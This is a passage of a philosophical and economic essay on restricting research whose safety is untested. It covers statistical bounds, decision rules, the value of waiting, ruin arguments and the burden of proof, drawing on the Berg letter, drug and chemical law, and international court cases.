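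Even a low bound on the accident rate may leave too much risk when the worst accident is a disaster. Three thousand clean trials put the rate below about one in a thousand. That might be acceptable if the worst accident would injure one technician, but if it could kill a million people, the same bound allows an average of up to 1,000 deaths per trial. If clean trials were its only evidence, a laboratory would need three million of them to bring that average below one. If the true rate were one in a million, that many trials would have about a 95% chance of detecting the danger, but detecting it would mean causing an accident that could kill a million people.

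It is safer to study the steps that lead to the disaster. If an accident requires four independent failures, a laboratory can test each one separately under harmless conditions. Three hundred trials of each step without a failure put each failure rate below about 1%, and the chance of all four together below roughly one in a hundred million. That takes 1,200 trials instead of hundreds of millions. But the estimate holds only if the failures are independent, and it leaves out any route to the accident that the testers didn't think of.

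The worst disasters raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record them. This is an observation selection effect, which arises when the way people collect evidence determines what they can find. The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated such effects with a fisherman whose net lets small fish escape, so he catches only large fish, however many small ones are in the sea.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the idea to extinction. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a giant volcanic eruption has a probability *P* of happening in a given period, and humanity has a probability *Q* of surviving it. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share that includes the catastrophe is

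*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking a planet like Earth, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, it strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also remain on the 500 planets it missed, so only 50 of the 550 populated planets, about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from history would get about 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. If nobody could survive, every remaining population would have a clean record however high the risk had been, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in such a record.

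Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Philosophers who discuss it often use the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but it seems reasonable for him to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By analogy, humanity's long survival would be some evidence that its surroundings are not very dangerous. The analogy is imperfect, because the prisoner existed before the shots and could have calculated his chances, whereas nobody was around to do so before the asteroid impacts and eruptions of the distant past.

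People can often avoid the dispute by using other evidence. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly instead of counting craters on Earth, and estimate the risk from a passing star by studying the stars near the Sun. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural disasters that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors. A laboratory accident that killed thousands of people would leave plenty of witnesses, so this effect is no reason to discount the safety record of most research.

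### What Berg's premise leaves out

Berg's premise fits the situation in 1974 well. Any harm would almost certainly have gone undetected, so the absence of observed harm gave scientists almost no reason to change their minds. Anyone who cited it as proof of safety was arguing from ignorance.

But missing data do not establish danger either. A biologist who thinks there is a 10% chance of hazard should still think so after learning that nobody has checked. So Berg's argument also needed a plausible mechanism of harm.

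The word "establish" also obscures differences in the strength of evidence. A study with a 50% chance of detecting a hazard establishes very little, but if it finds no harm, it halves the odds that the experiment is hazardous. That may be enough to go ahead when the possible harm is minor and far too little when it is catastrophic, but Berg's premise leads to the same verdict in both cases.

The reason the data are missing also matters. Suppose a company has tested its product but published nothing, and companies like it publish 90% of their reassuring results and 30% of their alarming ones. If the product had a 10% chance of being hazardous beforehand, the lack of published results raises that chance to about 44%, so the missing data are evidence of danger. Nobody suspected Berg and his colleagues of hiding results, so in 1974 the lack of data was no reason to think the experiments more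 dangerous than they had seemed before.

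## What could justify restricting research before any harm is shown?

Suppose a laboratory is considering a line of research that nobody has tested for harm. The research would be worth 100 if safe and would do 1,000 worth of harm if not, in money or any other common unit. The best available guess is that the chance of harm is 5%. On average the research is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and dropping it is worth nothing, so a laboratory that decided by the average would start at once. Anyone who wants to restrict the research has to show that the average leaves something out, or that the laboratory has a better choice than starting or giving up.

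### The cost of a mistake

No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure a scientist needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A manufacturer must be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

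Before the first atomic explosion, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to accept that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, a harm nobody had observed. Rudner also wanted to know how high a probability they had required, and whether they had consciously asked that question.

His point has a simple mathematical form. If research is worth *B* when safe and costs *L* when harmful, and *h* is the probability of harm, then going ahead beats giving up as long as (1 − *h*)*B* is greater than *hL*, which means

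*h* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

With a benefit of 100, the limit is about 9.1% for a loss of 1,000 and just under 1% for a loss of 10,000. If a test detects a hazard, when there is one, 50% of the time, a clean result lowers a 10% chance of hazard to 5.3%, which meets the first limit but not the second. To meet the second, the test would need a detection rate of at least 91%.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) denied that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. On the usual version of this view, they report how probable a hypothesis is, and other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is.

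Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a widespread pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. For the 1990 count, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request, and they settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce more false negatives, and an official who sees only the final count cannot correct for that.

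The study was also small, with 50 female rats at each dose. Douglas points out that it would have missed an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred. Some scientists still read the lack of a significant effect at the lowest dose as a sign that small amounts are safe. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive when scientists can supply a good probability. For a hazard nobody has studied, they usually can't, so someone has to choose which error to risk. Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued that in such cases regulators should worry more about false negatives, because the public suffers most of the resulting harm and has seldom consented to it. Carl Cranor has made a related case against demanding laboratory standards of proof before regulating toxic substances.

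Inductive risk therefore applies to research with no demonstrated harm, but it doesn't always favour restriction. The laboratory's 5% chance of harm is below the 9.1% limit, so even someone who fully counts the loss should prefer to go ahead.

### The worst case

The calculation is only as reliable as the 5% estimate. If the laboratory has no well-founded probability, it could use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It could lose 1,000 by starting the research and would lose nothing by dropping it, so under maximin it drops the research. It would still drop the research if it later learned that the chance of harm was one in a billion.

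This makes maximin a poor rule for general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
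- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The 1974 letter from Berg and his colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions, though they did not use them. Nobody had figures for any of the steps between an altered gut bacterium and a case of cancer, so the probability was unknown. It would have been unacceptable for a cancer-causing bacterium to spread from person to person, but acceptable to go a few months without certain experiments. The threat was fairly realistic for SV40 and toxin genes, but much less so for frog genes, which the signers did not ask anyone to stop using.

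The doubtful condition is the one that requires decision-makers to care little about the possible gains. Francis Black thought that delaying cancer research would cost lives, and someone who agreed with him could hardly meet that condition. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. But Black was comparing deaths with deaths, so it is hard to see why those on one side should count for so much more. The better defence of the letter is that a short pause only postponed most of the gains. Gardiner's conditions could therefore support a deferral until the planned meeting in early 1975, but would have given much weaker support to a ten-year halt.

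*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Under ambiguity aversion, people who cannot assign precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Under risk avoidance, people give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. A laboratory that paused research because of ambiguity aversion could resume once a study produced a reliable estimate that the probability of harm was low, but one that paused because of risk avoidance might still not resume.

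Some economists prefer minimax regret, a rule that also counts missed benefits. The decision-maker works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which this difference, the regret, is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. The lake's death would cost 12, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals at a cost of 5. If the treatment failed, the total loss would be 17, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But doing nothing when the treatment would have worked brings a regret of 7, while a useless treatment brings a regret of only 5, so minimax regret favours the treatment. Hansson thinks maximin gives the truly precautionary answer here. Someone who sees research as a possible treatment, as Black did, will find minimax regret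 fairer. For the laboratory the two rules agree, because starting could bring a regret of 1,000 and giving up a regret of only 100.

### What waiting can buy

Besides starting or giving up, the laboratory could wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed economists why waiting may be valuable. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide later. If it waits, it may learn how much the valley is worth and can still flood it, but if it floods the valley now, it cannot use what it later learns. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

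Suppose waiting costs the laboratory 5 and pays for a safety study that raises no false alarms and detects a real hazard with probability *q*. There are three possibilities:

- The research is safe (95%). The study finds nothing, and the laboratory goes ahead and gains 100.
- The research is harmful and the study detects this (5% × *q*). The laboratory gives up the research and loses nothing further.
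- The research is harmful and the study misses it (5% × (1 − *q*)). The laboratory goes ahead and loses 1,000.

Waiting is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − *q*) × 1,000 − 5 = 40 + 50*q*

Since proceeding now is worth 45, waiting pays only if *q* is above 10%.

| Chance that the study detects a real hazard | Value of waiting | Compared with proceeding now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5 worse |
| 5% | 42.5 | 2.5 worse |
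| 10% | 45 | the same |
| 50% | 65 | 20 better |
| 95% | 87.5 | 42.5 better |

Even a rather weak study is worth waiting for here, because the possible loss is so much larger than the loss from the delay. But if the laboratory pauses and nobody studies anything, *q* is zero and the laboratory has wasted 5.

Containment can also make a pause worthwhile. If the laboratory uses the time to build barriers that would prevent the harm with probability *q*, the value of waiting is again 40 + 50*q*. This fits the 1974 letter, since its signers would have accepted either a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate containment. The argument does not support a pause that yields neither information nor containment, however frightening the research is.

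It also limits how long a pause can be worthwhile. A perfect study would reduce the laboratory's expected loss by 50, so no study can justify a delay that loses more than that. If each year of delay loses the laboratory 5, it should not wait more than ten years, even for a perfect study.

The harm has to be irreversible too. Suppose the laboratory could stop at the first sign of trouble and limit its loss to 100. Proceeding now would then be worth 90 and waiting would be worth 85 + 5*q, so even a perfect study (q = 1) would only make waiting as good as proceeding. The laboratory might as well start and watch carefully, provided the first sign would come early enough to limit the loss.

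Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption often fails for research, which may be the only source of the missing data. The laboratory may still be able to run a small trial first. If a trial costs 5 and carries one-hundredth of the full harm, it is worth running when its chance of detecting a hazard is above 11%, a threshold only slightly higher than for a harmless study. This calculation does not apply to an organism that can spread from the first trial.

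Economists disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how serious the damage is. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich identify three effects that may support early prevention, arising from irreversibility, precaution about the future and aversion to ambiguity. But in another work they concede that the advice to stay flexible under greater uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because people also change how much wealth they pass on to the future when it looks more uncertain. Their doubts matter most for choices such as carbon emissions, which a society can adjust a little at a time. They matter less for a laboratory deciding whether to begin one experiment, since that choice is closer to all or nothing,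 like the decision to flood the valley.

### Losses nobody can recover from

The laboratory could survive a loss of 1,000 and try something else. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) address losses that make another attempt impossible, which they call ruin.

Averages are misleading when ruin is possible. Suppose a gambler stakes everything, round after round, on a bet that triples the money half the time and otherwise loses it all. The average result grows by half each round, reaching about 58 times the original stake after ten rounds. But by then 1,023 of every 1,024 such gamblers have nothing, and the average comes entirely from the one who won every time. Humanity is in the position of a single gambler, with no others whose winnings could offset its ruin.

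Small risks also accumulate. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* independent exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures and 63% after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues add that anyone who finds a "one-off" risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable for the same reason. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin from an activity as if ruin were inevitable, and that whoever proposes the activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

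They intend this for the narrow class of cases in which harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident, however terrible, would remain local, but include genetically modified crops because these can spread, breed with wild plants and enter much of the food supply. They do not accept a clean record as proof of safety, because evidence of ruin would come too late to prevent it. Instead they ask whether the harm could spread, which they think analysts can often determine without knowing exactly what the harm would be.

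Their argument therefore applies directly to research whose safety nobody has tested. It does not cover an experiment that could at worst kill the people in the room, but it might cover one that uses a self-copying organism. The laboratory would then have to change the experiment until ruin was no longer possible, perhaps by using an organism that cannot survive outdoors.

The weakest part of the argument is its use of infinity. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any probability of it, however small, outweighs every finite gain. But this gives a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same expected harm as a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the calculation could not justify even a safety measure that reduced the risk from one in ten to one in a trillion. A critic at The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, agrees that tolerance for the risk of extinction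 should be almost zero but would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. If a quadrillion people would otherwise live in the future, it amounts to about 1,000. The harm from extinction can therefore be enormous but finite, in which case the expected harm still depends on the probability.

Benefits may be very large as well. A contributor to Andrew Gelman's blog (2015) doubted that modified crops must have limited benefits but unlimited potential harms. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) applies to that paper the physicist David Deutsch's charge that avoiding everything not known to be safe is "blind pessimism". Refusing every risk of ruin would also rule out research that could reduce other risks of ruin by more than it adds. If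 natural pandemics carried a yearly extinction risk of one in ten thousand, and an experiment with a single one-in-a-million extinction risk led to vaccines that halved the pandemic risk, the vaccines would remove fifty times as much risk in their first year as the experiment added.

Taleb and colleagues avoid forbidding everything by treating some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. They note that nobody would be here if it hadn't. But this is the selection effect that Ćirković and colleagues described, and it makes the survival record weaker evidence than it appears.

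Repeated risks lead to almost certain ruin if they stay at the same level, but not if they fall fast enough. If the first risk is one in ten thousand and each later risk is half the one before, the total never exceeds one in five thousand. So the ruin argument supports a strict limit on the total risk a society accepts from all its research. It also gives a reason to refuse an experiment that looks tolerable alone, if many laboratories will run others like it.

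Critics have also questioned whether modified crops belong in this class. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik objects that none of the studies the paper draws on points to the kind of ruin it defines. He is right that being able to spread does not make a gene destructive. A harmless gene may also spread widely, so the argument still needs a plausible account of how spread would lead to ruin.

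### Believing the worse forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had argued for a similar prohibition on moral grounds in the 1970s. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes his rule that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He reasoned that modern technology changes the whole world, so people can no longer judge its effects by analogy with the past. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

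Jonas's rule would cover research with no demonstrated harm, since forecasts are the only evidence available. Jonas could also explain why experts should not settle on a midpoint between a good forecast and a bad one. People may gamble with their own property, but a scientist who gambles with humanity's existence risks something that belongs to everyone, including people not yet born. In the laboratory's case, however, humanity's existence is not at stake, so the rule gives no reason to stop.

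Fear is also a poor guide to which forecasts deserve attention, because a rule that always favoured the worst prediction would let whoever imagined the worst outcome decide. An editor's introduction to Jonas, in *The Heuristics of Fear*, describes him as hoping to be a Cassandra in reverse, whose warnings people would believe and act on, so that the predicted disasters would not happen. But when no disaster follows a warning, the record may not show whether the warning prevented it or there was never any danger. People who followed Jonas would need separate evidence about the mechanism of the predicted harm to find out whether their fear had been justified.

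### Fitting the precaution to the evidence

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) shows how to act on such worries without treating every threat as ruinous. Steel calls a precaution proportionate if it is the cheapest one that meets the safety target and is also consistent, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies it does not also justify forbidding it.

Suppose the laboratory decides to start only if the chance of harm is at most 1%. If it counted every imaginable harm, it would also have to count patients who might die because of the delay, and the same standard would rule out the pause. It therefore needs a stricter standard for which harms to count, such as requiring a mechanism that known facts support. If only the harm from the research meets that standard, the laboratory can compare precautions. A public register would cost little but leave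 the chance of harm at 5%. Giving up the research would remove the danger but forgo an expected gain of 45. A study costs only 5, and if its detection power is at least 81%, finding nothing lowers the chance of harm to 1% or less.

That study is much stronger than the one a laboratory going by averages would need, which has a power of just over 10%. If the best available study had a power of 50%, finding no harm would still leave a 2.6% chance of harm. Going by averages, the laboratory should then go ahead, but under its own safety target of 1% it would have to add containment or look for a safer version of the experiment before considering whether to give up. The target is a judgment about how bad each mistake would be, and two careful laboratories could use Steel's method and set it differently.

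## Who should have to prove what, and how strongly?

Two laboratories can each follow their own safety target until someone outside objects. Then they need a rule for settling the dispute, and people usually ask who has "the burden of proof". The Wingspread participants put it on the proponent. The phrase covers three separate choices: who must bring enough evidence for the question to be considered (the burden of production), who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive (the burden of persuasion), and how strong the evidence has to be (the standard of proof).

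English criminal law divides the burden of proof in a way that suits research fairly well. A person charged with murder who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it before the jury can consider the claim (the burden of production). The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did not act in self-defence (the burden of persuasion). This spares prosecutors from disproving every imaginable defence.

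A rule for research could work the same way. A critic would first have to produce some evidence that an experiment might be dangerous; otherwise, the laboratory could go ahead without answering her. If she did, the laboratory would have to show that the experiment was safe enough, and hold off if the evidence stayed inconclusive.

### What the standard does

Courts seldom attach numbers to their standards of proof, but numbers help show how the standard and the burden of persuasion work together. Suppose a decision-maker has looked at all the evidence and estimated the probability of harm.

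| Who must persuade | Of what | Research may go ahead if the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Harmful, with 95% confidence | below 95% |
| Critic | More likely harmful than not | 50% or less |
| Researcher | More likely safe than not | below 50% |
| Researcher | Safe, with 90.9% confidence | 9.1% or less |
| Researcher | Safe, with 95% confidence | 5% or less |
| Researcher | Safe, with certainty | zero |

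When the standard of proof is "more likely than not", moving the burden from the critic to the researcher changes almost nothing. When the standard is 95%, the move lowers the chance of harm at which work must stop from 95% to 5%. A rule that leaves the burden with the critic can still be strict if the standard is low enough. Suppose a laboratory stands to gain 100 if its research is harmless and lose 1,000 if it is harmful. To maximize its expected gain, it should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 9.1%. A rule could set that limit by requiring the researcher to show safety with 90.9% confidence, or by letting a critic stop the work by showing a 9.1% chance of harm.

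When nobody has tested whether research is safe, the decision-maker usually has no single estimate of the chance of harm. If reasonable estimates run from 1% to 40%, neither side can show that the chance is above or below 9.1%, and whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses. In such cases, who bears that burden matters a great deal, even under a moderate standard of proof.

Researchers often protest that they cannot prove a negative. They are right if the standard is certainty, but people regularly prove negatives to a lower standard, as the team that looked for XMRV in patients' blood did. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of being hazardous, and a test that never raises false alarms finds nothing. To bring the chance of hazard down to 1%, the test needs a 91% chance of detecting a real hazard. For 0.1% it needs 99.1%, and for one in a million about 99.9991%. Only a perfect test would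 bring the chance to zero. Neither researchers nor their critics could meet a standard of certainty, so the protest is a good objection to that standard, but it does not show that researchers shouldn't have to make the case for safety.

### Who should lose when nobody knows

The researcher usually has better access to the evidence. In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice in a case about French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that a country complaining of damage may struggle to prove it because the country responsible holds most of the relevant facts. The burden of proof also affects whether laboratories test for harm. When critics must make the case, a laboratory has little reason to test, because the results can only count against it. Requiring the laboratory to make the case for safety gives it a reason to test, because it needs the results to get permission.

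If a laboratory knows more about the risks of its work than its critics do, that is a strong reason to make it run tests and publish the results (a burden of production). It is a weaker reason to decide against the laboratory when honest tests are inconclusive. A company that has sold a chemical for twenty years knows far more about it than its neighbours do, but a scientist planning a new experiment may know little more about its dangers than her critics.

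The researcher also controls the hazard. Pollack could suggest that Berg use a different virus, but only Berg could switch viruses, weaken the bacterium or build better barriers. If inconclusive evidence counts against researchers, they have a reason to look for a version of the experiment that is easier to defend.

A company that profits from a product while strangers bear the risk has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt. The argument is less clear for research. A scientist may advance their career by developing a cancer treatment, but most of the benefit goes to patients, who could lose as much from a wrongly blocked experiment as bystanders could from a wrongly permitted one.

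People who think critics of research should bear the burden of persuasion often appeal to freedom of inquiry. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, states that scientific research shall be free of constraint. If scientists must persuade an official before they start, the official can block unwelcome work by calling it unsafe. This worry is serious for a historian who wants to read an archive or a chemist who wants to publish a theory. It has less force for an experiment that could infect people outside the laboratory, because freedom of inquiry does not obviously include the freedom to put others at risk.

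Cost is a more practical objection. By the rule of three, lowering the bound on an accident rate from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many accident-free trials. If each trial costs 1,000 euros, the total rises from 300,000 to 3 million euros. A large company might be able to pay that, but a university group might not be able to afford even the lower amount. The work would then pass to whoever had the most money, and they might not do it carefully. One remedy is to let a public body produce the evidence, as Berg and his colleagues proposed when they asked the NIH to evaluate the hazards. That doesn't settle who loses if the results are inconclusive.

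Critics can also think up a frightening scenario in an afternoon, while testing it on animals may take years and cost millions. If every scenario put the burden of persuasion on the laboratory, opponents could stop its work without knowing anything. I think this objection defeats a rule that requires nothing of critics, but making them produce a modest amount of evidence first largely answers it.

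People in free societies may generally do whatever the law does not forbid without a licence, and anyone they harm can sue afterwards. That presumption works well when a court can identify the victims and the person responsible can compensate them. It offers little protection against an organism that spreads to millions of people, because no laboratory could pay for the damage.

Together, these arguments favour splitting the burden of proof. The critic should have to give a reason for concern, and the laboratory should respond with whatever evidence it can reasonably obtain. If the evidence stays inconclusive, the critic has the stronger claim when the harm could spread or be irreversible, and the laboratory does when it could contain or repair the harm.

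### Drugs and chemicals

American drug law puts both burdens on the company. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but could start selling if the agency did not object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval. The company must now supply adequate tests of safety and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, and the FDA must refuse the drug if either falls short. The standard is well below certainty. The FDA weighs risks against benefits, so it may approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

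The rule for research on the same drug is less strict. Before testing a new drug on people, the company generally submits its animal data and trial plan, then waits 30 days. It may then begin unless the FDA halts the trial, which the agency can do if the data are insufficient to assess the risk. The company still has to produce evidence, but it can start the trial if the FDA doesn't respond, whereas it can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval.

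The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, has the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. For most chemicals, this shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the company, although people often describe it as reversing the burden of proof. Registration is not a finding of safety, and authorities that want to restrict a registered substance must still show an unacceptable risk. The burden of persuasion shifts to the company only for certain substances of very high concern. It must then show that it adequately controls the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

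The United States' Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put much more of the burden of proof on the regulator. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over the safety data it had, but it did not have to create any. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. To order tests, the agency generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it was substantial. The EPA could therefore need data on a chemical's danger before it could order tests to get more, and companies had good reason not to collect any.

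To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder remedies. Asbestos had killed many people by then, so under these rules the party seeking a restriction could fail even with abundant evidence of harm.

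Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide on every new chemical before production starts, and the company may proceed without restrictions only if the agency finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the agency has too little information, it must impose restrictions, so missing data now counts against the company. The EPA can also order tests without first finding a risk. But to restrict a chemical already in use, it must still show that the risk is unreasonable.

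Both chemical laws largely exempt laboratories. REACH does not require registration below one tonne a year and has a further exemption for product research, while the American law exempts small quantities for research. Exempting small quantities makes sense for a solvent, since a gram can do much less harm than a tonne, but it would make no sense for a bacterium that can multiply from a gram to a tonne by itself.

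### Three disputes in court

In August 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine a case it had decided in 1974, because France was about to resume underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls. The court refused by 12 votes to 3. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the majority held that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, so only new atmospheric tests could reopen it. The majority therefore did not decide whether the underground tests were safe.

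Weeramantry, dissenting, saw two ways to handle proof. The court could ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a hearing unless France answered it. Or it could presume that the tests would cause damage unless France proved them safe. He considered the presumption well enough established in international law to use, but found that New Zealand succeeded even without it. Writing about radioactive waste at sea, he said that if the danger was "within the bounds of reasonable possibility", those who claimed the activity was safe had to establish this.

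New Zealand had described how the harm could happen. An explosion about 1,000 metres down would leave a chamber full of radioactive material in already cracked rock that water moved through. After a visit in 1987, the underwater explorer Jacques Cousteau had concluded that leakage could occur within 100 to 300 years. France replied that radioactivity on Mururoa, one of the two atolls, was lower than in New Zealand. But a low reading in 1995 would be expected whether or not the atoll was going to leak a century later, so it was almost no evidence about the danger. Weeramantry was right to treat the atoll's long-term safety as the main question. He also thought an environmental impact assessment could settle it, and that France could carry one out.

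Unlike his dissent, the ruling on hormones in beef was binding, and it was less favourable to precaution. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel put the burden of justifying the ban on the Europeans because it departed from international standards. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). The complaining countries first had to make a prima facie case, which the Europeans then had to answer.

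The Europeans still lost because they needed a risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban, and their studies of the hormones' general dangers did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. A government could still rely on qualified scientists who disagreed with the majority, and it did not have to show any minimum probability of harm. But it could not rely merely on the doubt that always remains because science is never completely certain. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* links the controversy over precaution in the WTO partly to the lack of definite standards of proof. A government that must supply a risk assessment to justify a ban may struggle to produce one when the research is missing.

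The European Union's Court of First Instance dealt with missing research more directly in September 2002. The Council of the European Union had banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, although nobody had proved this. Pfizer, the only producer of the banned drug virginiamycin, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and had not advised a ban.

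The court upheld the ban. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU institutions had to assess the science as thoroughly as possible and show sufficient scientific indications of a risk, but did not have to prove that the risk was real or serious. They could depart from their committee's advice only if their reasons were of at least the same scientific quality. Once they had met these requirements, Pfizer could win only by showing a manifest error, so the company would lose if the science remained inconclusive.

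The Court of First Instance also set a lower limit on what counts as a risk. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day about another of the antibiotics, it barred preventive measures based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". It also ruled out a demand for zero risk, since nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in animal feed will never cause harm. If authorities could act on conjecture alone, a company could defend itself only by proving that there was no risk, which nobody can do.

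### What a critic should have to bring

The court's test, that available data should adequately support the risk, is a useful starting point for setting a trigger threshold. This threshold is the evidence a critic must produce before a researcher has to respond. If there are no data on harm, that evidence has to come from somewhere else.

The critic should specify a mechanism by which the research could cause harm, because researchers can't test a claim that "something could go wrong". They can test whether bacterial DNA survives in the gut, or whether water flows through the rock beneath an atoll. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required similar detail for a defence of provocation in 1997. A man had been convicted of murdering his mother. The medical evidence suggested a sustained attack, and he might have lost his self-control, but nothing indicated what she could have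 said or done to provoke him. The Lords held that the jury did not have to consider provocation.

This requirement will miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Nobody could say what evidence would address such dangers, so the only responses would be to stop all new research or to watch for surprises, and watching is much less burdensome.

Anyone calling for precaution also needs to identify a route of exposure, because a dangerous substance can't harm people it never reaches. In the hormones dispute, the Europeans had evidence that hormones could be dangerous, but no adequate assessment of the danger from eating the treated meat. Pollack's objection to Berg's plan in 1971 was stronger, because the bacterium Berg planned to use lives in people. The frog genes in later experiments could have entered the body the same way, but nobody had described how they would cause disease there.

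Analogous cases can make up for gaps in either account. The institutions banned bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic in Alpharma's case, without asking their scientific committee about it. According to the court's press release, printed in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), they could rely on what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class. An analogy is useful only if the cases share the feature that would cause the harm. The comparison between Berg's altered bacteria and contaminated polio vaccine was weak on this point. Nobody should have to offer an analogous case, because the newest research would then be the hardest to question.

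The critic should not have to estimate a probability or produce data that only the laboratory could collect. Otherwise the threshold would recreate the EPA's old difficulty in ordering tests. Because this threshold is low, meeting it should only oblige the laboratory to answer the concern, perhaps after a short pause. A longer halt should require stronger evidence. Someone other than the laboratory should judge whether the critic has met the threshold.

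The threshold for investigating a suspected danger should depend on how much damage a missed danger could do. Suppose critics raise 1,000 scenarios, of which ten are real dangers, and a conclusive study of each costs 100,000 euros. Studying them all would cost 100 million. A threshold that selected nine of the real dangers and 91 of the other scenarios for study would reduce the cost to 10 million but miss one danger. The saving of 90 million would be worthwhile if the missed danger would do 1 million euros' worth of damage, but not if it would do 10 billion.

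## Does the principle contradict itself or forbid everything?

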